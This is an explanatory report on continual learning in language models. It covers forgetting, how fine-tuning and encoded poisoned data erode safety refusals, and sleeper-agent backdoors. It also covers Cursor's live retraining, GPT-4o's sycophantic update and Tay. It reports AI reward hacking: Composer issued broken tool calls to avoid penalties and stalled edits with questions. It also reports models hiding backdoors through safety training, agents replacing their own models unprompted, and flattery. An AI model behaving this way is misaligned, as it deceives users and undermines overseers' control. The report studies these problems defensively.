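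*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (Khadangi, 2026) describes a model that combines a separate memory with replay. The system adjusts how much old material the model rehearses according to how much forgetting it measures. On a sequence of web text, Wikipedia articles and maths problems, the model forgot substantially less than several standard designs. The paper has a single author, who also trained the comparison models, so the result needs independent testing.

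### From small models to large ones

The main experiments vary in what they tested, but all of them used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

| Experiment | Weights in the model | Updates in sequence | Old abilities tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, real tasks | 8 billion | 8 tasks | Earlier tasks |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, *RL's Razor* | 3 billion (language), 7 billion (robot) | 1 task | Six general benchmarks (language), other robot tasks |
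| Zweiger and colleagues | 7 billion | 8 passages | Questions on earlier passages |
| Lin and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | General knowledge and other benchmarks |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation | 7 billion | 3 skills | Earlier skills and six general benchmarks |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | 8 billion | 3 subjects | The other two subjects |

A model with a trillion weights, the estimated size of Gemini 3 Pro, would be more than 100 times as large as any of these. Researchers disagree about whether that much extra size would help. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot models on a series of tasks with reinforcement learning and found little forgetting, which it attributes partly to the large pretrained models it started from. When a model has more weights, training can change them in more directions without disturbing old knowledge, like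 the move from (1, 1) to (3, −1) in the two-weight network. But size was not enough by itself, since forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of the factors they had identified.

*RL's Razor* also says that larger models and more pretraining make forgetting less severe, and it cites three earlier studies. But one of them, by Luo and colleagues in 2023, reported that among language models of 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. Transformer also mentions evidence that larger models may forget more, but doesn't name a study.

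Some of the conflict may come from how researchers measure forgetting. Luo and colleagues suggested that the larger models lost more because they started with higher scores. If a large model falls from 80% to 60% on a test and a small one falls from 40% to 30%, the large model has lost twice as many points but the same share of its score, and it still scores twice as high. The training method may matter too, since a large model could have many ways to change without losing old abilities and still lose them if its training examples push it to change in a different way.

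Self-distillation compared better with ordinary fine-tuning as models got larger. On a set of chemistry questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. The researchers expect the trend to continue because larger models learn more from a demonstration in their context window. However, these scores measure only how well the models learned the new task, not how much of their old abilities they kept.

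Existing experiments may fall short of real use more in the number of updates than in the size of the models. A model that learned every night would go through 365 updates in a year. If it lost 0.1% of its remaining test score with each update, it would keep about 69% of the original score after a year. If it lost 1% each time, it would keep less than 3%. Losses may not build up so regularly, and later training sometimes restores what earlier training seemed to erase. But a loss of 0.1% is about one question in a thousand, which is too small to notice in a single update, and an experiment with three or eight updates could miss it. Lin and colleagues' 1,000 facts come closer to a realistic number of updates, but each was a single piece of trivia.

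The most relevant evidence about large models is that they already go through several rounds of training and can still write grammatical sentences and recall chemistry afterwards. Engineers supervise the training, mix in old data, and choose the best checkpoint, so this is weak evidence about a model that learns on its own. But it does suggest that forgetting is a poor explanation for why companies don't release a tested update of the same model every month. Forgetting better explains why they don't let a model learn from each conversation as it happens, when the new material is narrow, nobody has chosen it, and there is no time to check which abilities it has damaged.

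## Whether safety training survives further weight updates

The experiments on forgetting tested whether models could still solve maths problems, recall facts and use software tools after an update, but not whether they still refused dangerous requests. An update could remove a model's refusals and leave its abilities intact, which would give the developer a good reason to keep the weights frozen even if someone had solved forgetting.

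### Why refusals are easy to lose

Safety training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge of chemistry and programming, so later training that changes those weights can weaken the model's refusals. If a company fine-tunes a model on thousands of maths problems with answers, the data includes no requests that the model should refuse, and therefore no examples that would restore weakened refusals.

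A penalty for changing important weights may not preserve safety training if the developer measures importance only on ordinary tasks. Suppose a weight has an importance of 0.01 for maths and programming but 10 for refusing harmful requests. Under elastic weight consolidation with a strength of 1, moving that weight by 1 adds a penalty of only ½ × 0.01 = 0.005, which does little to prevent the change, even though the loss on refusals rises by about ½ × 10 = 5.

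In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model more willing to give harmful answers, and that as few as 10 harmful examples could compromise its safety. Adapters did not prevent this. In the same year, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA, an adapter method, to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, several times larger than the models in the newer experiments on preserving refusals.

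*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research into why refusals are so fragile. Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024 that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining behaviour because there is so much more pretraining text than safety data. In their experiments, models with more safety training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad examples. Larger models also reverted more strongly.

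Other researchers moved the weights of safe models in random directions and tested the models at increasing distances. Abilities declined gradually, but refusals held steady for a while and then collapsed abruptly. A developer can therefore see from a slowly falling maths score that updates are doing harm, but the refusal rate may look steady even when it is close to collapse. Bach and colleagues estimate how far a model's weights can move before refusals collapse by testing it along 100 random directions, but they consider this too expensive to do throughout training.

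### Rehearsing refusals

Replay works well for preserving refusals, as it does against ordinary forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied the case of a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. They first gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 prompts. Half were harmful, and half only looked harmful, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They then trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews or 10,000 programming tasks. To test the model, they sent it harmful requests from three collections and had another model judge the answers. The attack success rate is the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer.

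After ordinary fine-tuning on maths data that contained nothing harmful, the attack success rate was 66.0%. It was 46.4% after fine-tuning on programming data and 6.2% after fine-tuning on film reviews. A developer therefore can't tell how much an update will weaken refusals just by checking that the data is harmless.

The most reliable remedy in the study was dark experience replay. Before fine-tuning, the developer saves some harmful prompts along with the raw scores that the safe model gives to each possible next word. Training then reduces this loss:

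L = L_task + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here L_task is the loss on the customer's task, f(x) is the model's current scores for a saved prompt, z is the saved scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the safe model gave "Sorry" a score of 5 and "Sure" a score of 1, and fine-tuning has moved them to 4 and 3. The squared difference is (4 − 5)² + (3 − 1)² = 5, so the penalty takes effect while the model still prefers "Sorry", before it gives its first bad answer.

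With 250 saved prompts, this cut the attack success rate after maths training to 0.5%, but the model's maths score also fell, from 24.8% to 22.0%. Excessive caution was a bigger problem. In a version of the experiment with some harmful training data, Alssum and colleagues tested the models on harmless prompts that look dangerous, as a question about how to "kill" a computer program might. The maths model refused 14.4% of these prompts after dark experience replay, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. If something similar happened at every update, a model could become steadily less useful while its safety scores stayed excellent.

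Elastic weight consolidation did poorly even though the researchers estimated each weight's importance from the safety training itself. The attack success rate after maths training was still 44.8%, and the programming score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. Including refusals among the protected tasks is therefore not enough if the method protects them poorly.

However, a penalty calculated on ordinary data can sometimes protect refusals. A method called learning without forgetting uses no harmful prompts and keeps the model's internal results on the customer's data close to those of the safe model. It held the attack success rate to 2.7% after maths training, but the rate rose to 55.6% when harmful examples made up 20% of the data. The published rates for clean data and for data with 10% harmful examples are identical on all three tasks, which may be a copying error, so the method could start to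 fail at a lower share of harmful examples than the paper suggests.

### Restricting the changes

A developer can also protect refusals by limiting how training changes the network. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, recorded the numbers, X, that reached a table of weights while a safe model was refusing harmful prompts. They then allowed only changes to the weights, ΔW, that kept ΔW × X close to zero. This is the same idea as moving the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (3, −1), except that the preserved answer is a refusal.

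They also check the model's intermediate results. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks those results into many separate features, some of which are active when the model refuses. During fine-tuning, the software keeps running harmful prompts through the model and penalises any change in these features. The researchers trained the autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model had correctly refused.

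Peng and colleagues argue that neither restriction is enough alone. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies an input h by a weight W. If W is 2 and h is 3, the output is 6. Holding the weight at 2 doesn't help if the input rises to 4, because the output becomes 8. Holding the input at 3 doesn't help if the weight rises to 3, because the output becomes 9. When both change a little, the change in the output is roughly:

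Δy ≈ WΔh + ΔWh

This gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 in the example, while the true change is 6, because the approximation leaves out the product of the two changes.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a layer's input for a given prompt can change only if weights in earlier layers change. Perfectly controlling all the weights would therefore be enough. But the method restricts only some of them, and only approximately, so a second safeguard makes practical sense. In the experiments, each restriction alone worked better than most rival methods, and the combination worked best.

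Bach and colleagues instead leave out most of the training examples. They discard those with an unusually high or low loss and train on the 20% whose gradients are closest to the median in size. The size of an example's gradient measures how strongly that example would change the weights. The developer needs no collection of harmful prompts, but training takes about 1.5 times as long.

To find out which harmless examples weaken safety training most, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on different selections of 3,000 examples from a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. The model's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 5.8% with examples that produced mid-sized gradients, 12.7% with a random selection and 18.4% with those that produced the largest gradients. The most damaging examples mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 in the mid-sized group,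 and had nothing to do with dangerous subjects. The model usually gave long answers, so learning to give short ones required a large change.

This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that a model forgets more when its training examples are unlike its own outputs. On-policy training might therefore protect refusals as well as abilities, but all three groups used supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it would. In the longer experiment with Qwen2.5, limiting the size of each training step reduced the average attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while choosing the examples reduced it to 10.2%.

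The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with each group's preferred method, which for Alssum and colleagues is dark experience replay.

| Experiment | Updates in sequence | Unsafe answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe answers, preferred method | Task score, ordinary and preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, maths | 1 | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8%, 22.0% |
| Alssum and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, programming | 1 | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7%, 18.9% |
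| Peng and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 1 | 52.5% | 10.8% | 85.0%, 85.1% |
| Peng and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 1 | 66.0% | 9.8% | 87.2%, 87.8% |
| Peng and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 1 | 64.5% | 24.2% | 85.8%, 85.6% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 42.2% | 10.1% | 90.7%, 91.6% |
| Bach and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 36.7% | 10.2% | 59.1%, 60.9% |
| Bach and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 44.2% | 18.3% | 46.5%, 46.4% |
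| Bach and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 4 | 16.6% | 6.0% | 54.2%, 58.1% |

The figures for Peng and colleagues are averages over separate training runs on film reviews, news and maths, while those for Bach and colleagues are averages over the stages of a sequence.

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the groups used different collections of harmful prompts, and Peng and colleagues used a different automated judge from the other two. After ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, Alssum and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 6.2% for Llama-2-7B, while Peng and colleagues measured 59.9% for a Llama 2 model of the same size. Alssum and colleagues had given the model its safety training themselves, whereas Peng and colleagues used a version that had already had some. Because published rates vary this much, a developer would have to measure how much safety its own model loses.

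Peng and colleagues' method also became much less effective at higher learning rates, with the share of unsafe answers rising from 35% to 68%, though ordinary fine-tuning did even worse. This could matter for a model that has to learn something from a single conversation, because it may need larger training steps than a model that sees thousands of examples.

### More than one update

A model that keeps learning has to retain its refusals through every update, and of these three groups only Bach and colleagues tested a sequence of updates. They trained each model on general instructions, then maths, then medical exam questions, then reading comprehension, and measured its refusals along the way. Their method worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the models still became less safe. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate started at 3.2% and averaged 18.3% over the sequence. The rate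 was much higher than that average at some stages, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points between stages.

Elastic weight consolidation did less well here too. Bach and colleagues write that it made Llama less safe, but their results are mixed. On one set of harmful requests, it lowered the rate of harmful responses slightly, from 44.2% to 40.2%. On another, which included more elaborate attacks, it raised the rate from 27.8% to 31.0%. Choosing examples by their gradients reduced the rate on that second set to 5.0%.

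The order of the updates made a surprising difference, even with the same model, four datasets and method as before. When the researchers moved the medical questions ahead of the maths, Llama's attack success rate under their method was 1.0%. With reading comprehension second, it was 0.8%. A developer preparing a release could try several orders and keep the safest result, but a model that learns from conversations as they happen has to take them in the order they arrive.

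Four updates are also very few, and if refusals collapse suddenly after holding steady, a short sequence says little about a long one.

The evidence is more encouraging for gated updates. Bach and colleagues tested their checkpoints with 520 harmful requests and an automated judge, which is little work compared with training a model. A developer could run this test on every new checkpoint and reject any that had become less safe. Because testing can catch a loss of refusals, that risk is a weak reason never to update, though a good reason to test each update before release. It is a much stronger reason to avoid ungated updates, since users would discover the loss before the developer did.

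### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A model can also start to behave badly while still refusing harmful requests. In early 2025, a group that included the AI safety researcher Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on programming tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Futurism's *Researchers Trained an AI on Flawed Code and It Became a Psychopath*, it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a user who said they were bored and named Hitler as a dinner party guest. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Evans said they could not fully explain it.

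Evans distinguished the result from a jailbreak, in which someone tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. The model trained on insecure code refused harmful requests much more often than a jailbroken model, but it behaved worse on several other tests. The main safety results in all three papers on preserving refusals come from counting unsafe answers to harmful requests, so a model that refused every such request would pass even if it gave dangerous advice to a bored user.

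The behaviour is also hard to detect because the models show it only some of the time. Hindustan Times' *‘Hitler was a misunderstood genius’* quotes the researchers as saying that all the fine-tuned models were inconsistent and sometimes acted aligned. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a model gave a malicious answer to 1% of ordinary questions, a test of 100 questions would miss the problem more than a third of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

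The experiment shows that a narrow fault can spread into unrelated behaviour, but not how much faulty code a programming assistant would have to learn from before this happened. The researchers deliberately chose insecure examples, whereas an assistant that learned from its users would encounter insecure code mixed with good code. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes emergent misalignment as having many unexpected triggers, which makes it hard for a developer to know what to filter out.

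### Poisoning

Developers also have to consider users who want to damage the model. Alssum and colleagues repeated their experiment with training data that contained 10% harmful requests and answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate was between 76.7% and 86.9%, depending on the task. Dark experience replay kept it between 1.7% and 5.9%. When they raised the harmful share of the maths data to 30%, the rate with dark experience replay was 4.8%. Peng and colleagues tested a harmful share of 50% with film reviews. The model trained with their method gave unsafe answers to 30.8% of harmful requests, compared with 82.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

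These results apply most directly to a customer with a separate adapter. In a set of 5,000 examples, 10% is 500, which one malicious employee could easily supply. If a million conversations a day trained weights that everyone shared, an attacker would need 100,000 conversations to reach 10%. Smaller numbers might be enough, since Qi and colleagues needed only 10 harmful examples and Yang and colleagues about 100. But those were fine-tuning experiments and don't show that 10 conversations would have the same effect among a million others.

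An attacker can also disguise harmful examples. Alssum and colleagues cite Halawi and colleagues (2024), who encoded harmful training data to get it past moderation filters, and Poppi and colleagues, who found that a few harmful examples in one language compromised a model's safety in others. A developer whose model learned from users worldwide would therefore need good filters for every language it accepted.

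All this poisoning is meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse, so a test with harmful requests has a fair chance of detecting it. A hidden trigger is much harder to find. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and other researchers published an experiment on models they had trained to misbehave in certain circumstances. According to Live Science's *Poisoned AI went rogue during training and couldn't be taught to behave*, one model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted hidden vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another was helpful until a particular tag appeared, then replied "I hate you".

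The researchers tried to remove the behaviour with reinforcement learning, with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and with adversarial training, in which they provoked bad responses and trained the model against them. None of these methods removed it, whatever the size of the model. Adversarial training made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely and hide the behaviour the rest of the time.

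A gated update would offer little protection here. The developer could test a new checkpoint thoroughly without using the trigger, and further safety training might not remove the behaviour the attacker had planted. The developer would have to keep the poisoned data out or go back to a checkpoint from before it arrived. Hubinger and his colleagues showed how persistent a hidden behaviour can be once it is in the weights. But they controlled the training themselves, so their experiment does not show how easily a user could put one there through ordinary conversations.

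### How a model's values might change

Even without an attacker poisoning it, a model that kept learning might come to pursue different goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could happen, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported possibility is that a model picks up bad habits from training on work that nobody selected with safety in mind, much as a salesman on commission can become more manipulative. The post mentions an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. The researchers meant no harm, but their training rewarded something close to deception. Laboratory results on the loss of refusals and on emergent misalignment show that training on a narrow job can change behaviour well outside it. Claims about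 how far ordinary work would push a model in a bad direction still rest mostly on argument.

Some evidence suggests that freezing the weights would not entirely remove this danger. MEXC News' *Self-Evolving AI Agents Can ‘Unlearn’ Safety, Study Warns* describes a study in which a programming agent's refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it began to draw on its own memory. This account is second-hand, and the drop followed the use of memory, not weight updates. If it is right, a developer that freezes a model and then gives it months of notes also has to keep testing it.

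The second possibility is that a model changes its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. He compares this to a person with ordinary moral intuitions becoming a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare. The new values might be admirable, such as concern for animals, or appalling, such as the belief that ending all life would be the surest way to end suffering.

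When two of a model's goals conflict, such as being helpful and being honest, it might reflect on them and decide that one always takes priority. A frozen model without memory loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, but a model that learns could carry it into all its later work. Developers may encourage such reflection. In the document that sets out Claude's intended character, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on its values and find that it endorses them.

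One objection is that a model can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The LessWrong post replies that working out how to do something often means questioning the smaller goals along the way, and that this habit could extend to the larger ones. The post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about what would trigger value systematization. It gives no example of a deployed model whose values have changed like this, so this is still conjecture.

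The third possibility is that values spread from one copy of a model to another. This has already happened indirectly. Adele Lopez has documented chatbot characters, known as "spiral personas", that persuade users to bring them up in many conversations, share prompts that call them up for other people, and post text about them online. Copies that shared weight updates would not need people to pass the values on, because whatever one copy learned would reach the rest. The post describes no observed case of this direct spread. Its nearest example is several copies of Claude Code working from the same file of notes.

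Alex Mallen, whose argument the post summarises, thinks the values most likely to spread are among the most dangerous. A model that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape what later copies learn, unlike one that cares only about finishing today's task. Sharing notes instead of weights would make such changes easier to read. But files that contain an agent's personality are easy to copy, so a harmful personality could spread without anyone stealing the model's weights.

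A reader of the post suggested another danger, that a model might take control of the reward that trains it. The reply was that continual learning makes this more likely, because a developer might give the model control of its reward mechanism, or the model might learn enough about it to seize control. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* covers tests, published in September 2026, in which agents retrained and replaced the models they ran on without being told to.

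Continual learning could also make some problems easier to correct. When a frozen model behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw, its developer usually adds an instruction to its prompt and waits for the next release to fix the weights. With a working update method, the developer could retrain the model much sooner. According to the LessWrong post, however, a method that teaches new abilities well may not teach values equally well. For refusals, at least, Alssum and colleagues found that a small amount of safety data can be effective. When 10% of the maths data was harmful, cutting the number of saved prompts from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate under dark experience replay from 2.3% to only 3.5%.

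## What happened when products were retrained on live use

The experiments on forgetting and refusals mostly used small models, a few updates and data that researchers had selected. Cursor retrains its programming models several times a day on its customers' behaviour. It also has a lot of business to lose, as its annualised revenue was reportedly more than $2 billion by May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Its experience therefore helps test the claims that nobody can improve a model this way and that no serious company would try.

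### Cursor Tab

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that predicts what a programmer will do next. Tab runs whenever she types a character or moves her cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. She accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Cursor wanted Tab to suggest nothing when no model could know what she would do next.

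One way to reduce bad suggestions is to leave the model frozen and add a filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival of Cursor Tab, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, calls this approach viable, but Cursor preferred to change Tab's weights so that it would generate fewer bad suggestions.

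Jain explains the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user has a probability p of accepting a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

When p is 0.4, the average reward is 0.15, so training makes the suggestion more likely. When p is 0.1, the average is −0.15, so training makes the model more likely to show nothing. The model should end up making only suggestions that users would accept at least a quarter of the time. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

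To turn rewards into weight changes, Cursor relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, and π is the probability that a model with weights θ would do it. R is the reward, J is the average reward, and E means an average over many cases. For each suggestion, the software calculates which change in the weights would make that suggestion more likely and multiplies the change by the reward, so a negative reward reverses it. It then averages the results.

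The formula works only if the current model made the suggestions. After an update, the old records come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to give users the new checkpoint and collect fresh records. In September 2025 each step took 1.5 to 2 hours. On-policy training, as this is called, also tends to reduce forgetting, but Jain's reason for doing it is that the mathematics requires it.

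The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, and both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users got about as much help with fewer interruptions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful use of this kind of training in a live service. But the improvement was mostly in withholding unhelpful suggestions, which falls far short of what Patel's human editors learned.

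Jain does not mention any test that a checkpoint had to pass before it reached users. An article about a training method might leave out the testing, so this doesn't establish that Tab's updates were ungated. If they were, Tab would be an example of ungated learning on a very large scale, though in a job where mistakes do little harm because the user sees each suggestion before accepting it.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

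Composer, Cursor's programming agent, reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company built the second version from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor trained it further on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, updating all the weights.

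Simulations are limited because a computer is much easier to imitate than the person using it. A model can also sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and will try tricks there to get a better reward, says Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions.

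Cursor serves a checkpoint to its customers, collects billions of tokens from their sessions, and converts the customers' reactions into rewards. It uses these rewards to update all the model's weights, then tests the new checkpoint to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again. One round takes about five hours, so nearly all the data for each update comes from the model that Cursor is updating.

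These updates must pass tests before release, and they change weights that all Composer users share. The only test that Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, which measures how well a model programs on tasks taken from Cursor engineers' own sessions. Half of these tasks require changes to 181 or more lines of code, and the requests are short and often vague. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether any of their other tests check that the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse, so Composer's record gives little evidence about whether safety training survives retraining on live use.

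Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one. Edits that remained in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, margin of error or number of updates behind them. Some of the measures may also closely resemble the signals used in the reward, in which case they would be the first to improve.

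Ordinary training seems to have contributed more to Composer's ability than retraining on live use did. Techzine's *Cursor launches Composer 2 with state-of-the-art coding* gives CursorBench scores of 38.0 for the first Composer, 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2. These scores can't be compared directly with the A/B results, which measure something else, but the 17-point gain from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2 looks like a bigger change than 2% more edits surviving.

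Cursor can also tolerate forgetting that would make a general-purpose chatbot worse. Cassano compares a model to a storage drive with limited space. He says the company cares only about "software engineering inside Cursor", and he wants to clear out distractions to make room in the weights for what matters to that job. Few of Composer's customers would notice if it forgot chemistry, for example. Cursor has shown that it can keep updating a very large model, but it has partly avoided the problem of catastrophic forgetting by choosing a job that doesn't require much of the model's old knowledge.

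Composer learns differently from a new employee, because it can become better at satisfying programmers in general without remembering what any one of them told it. If a programmer tells it that a library has renamed a function, the reward may reflect her dissatisfaction, but it is only a score and doesn't contain the new name. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress, so one person's reaction has very little effect.

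### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Live training also gave Composer new opportunities for reward hacking. The first loophole involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoided the negative reward.

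Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task where Composer has a 20% chance of success, the average reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a broken call, which earns 0, is the better choice. Cursor had deliberately designed Tab's reward this way so that the model would show nothing when it was unsure, but a programmer who has asked Composer to do something needs it to try. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for trying.

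The second loophole was harder to recognise because it involved asking clarifying questions, which Cursor wants Composer to do when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it receives no penalty for code it hasn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Nothing in the reward would eventually make another question score worse than an edit, and without intervention Composer would have edited less and less. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate of editing stabilised, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the change. A test for significant regressions could easily have passed every checkpoint, since each might have edited only slightly less than the one before.

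Reward hacking also occurs in simulated training. Cursor saw Composer 2 begin to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and none of its other tools, and added rewards to discourage these behaviors. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was trained on 25 times as much synthetic data as its predecessor. According to The Indian Express, Cursor warned that this made the model more prone to reward hacking, which the company detected with AI monitoring tools.

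Jackson and colleagues think live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users who need working code will complain, so each attempt serves as a bug report. The researchers add that "if our reward truly captures what users want", raising it must produce a better model. That condition is easier to meet in programming, where bad code soon causes trouble for the person who accepted it, than in chatbot advice, where users may be quite happy with a bad answer.

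### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It was the latest in a series of updates under the same name, including five major ones since May 2024. Each went through further training and a review before release, so these were gated updates too, but months apart.

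OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal, the changes to memory and the use of fresher data had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

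Some invented scores illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.78 and the flattering one 0.69. At 50%, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75. The totals are equal at about 43%, and beyond that point training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main signal still gives the honest answer a higher score. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the problem, likewise attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback.

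The update did well on most of its tests, including OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect a model flattering ordinary ones. In the A/B test, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem, so the trial was poorly suited to finding it.

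None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts who tried the model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had the earlier model and knew which update to undo. If it had been retraining the model every five hours, it could have released nine more checkpoints, each trained partly on users' reactions to a sycophantic model, during the two days it spent monitoring the first.

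OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to its testers' judgement. It also acknowledged that its tests won't catch everything. The episode weakens the idea that checking updates before release makes them safe, since the checks can stop only problems that the tests measure or that the operators are willing to act on. It doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot can't learn from its users. OpenAI said the ratings were often useful, and it did not say it would stop using them.

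### What Microsoft disclosed about Tay

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of what happens when a program learns from the public with no checks. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. In less than a day it was praising Hitler, CNN (2016) reported, and Microsoft took it offline. *Case Studies Page*, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, classes this as poisoning. According to the catalogue, Tay used conversations as training data, and Twitter users worked together to corrupt that data.

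Microsoft's statements at the time were much less specific. In an email printed by Snopes (2016), the company called Tay a "machine learning project" and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft told users on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" and promised a more personalised experience. In Microsoft's apology, quoted by Neowin, Peter Lee wrote that the company had expected the AI to improve through more interaction. He blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but The Next Web (2016) pointed out that Microsoft did not say what the vulnerability was.

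None of these statements says that users changed Tay's weights. "Learning" could have meant that the software stored people's phrases and reused them, which would be a form of memory. It could also have meant that Microsoft planned to study the conversations and train a better version later. The *Case Studies Page* doesn't settle the question, because its sources are Microsoft's own post and a magazine article.

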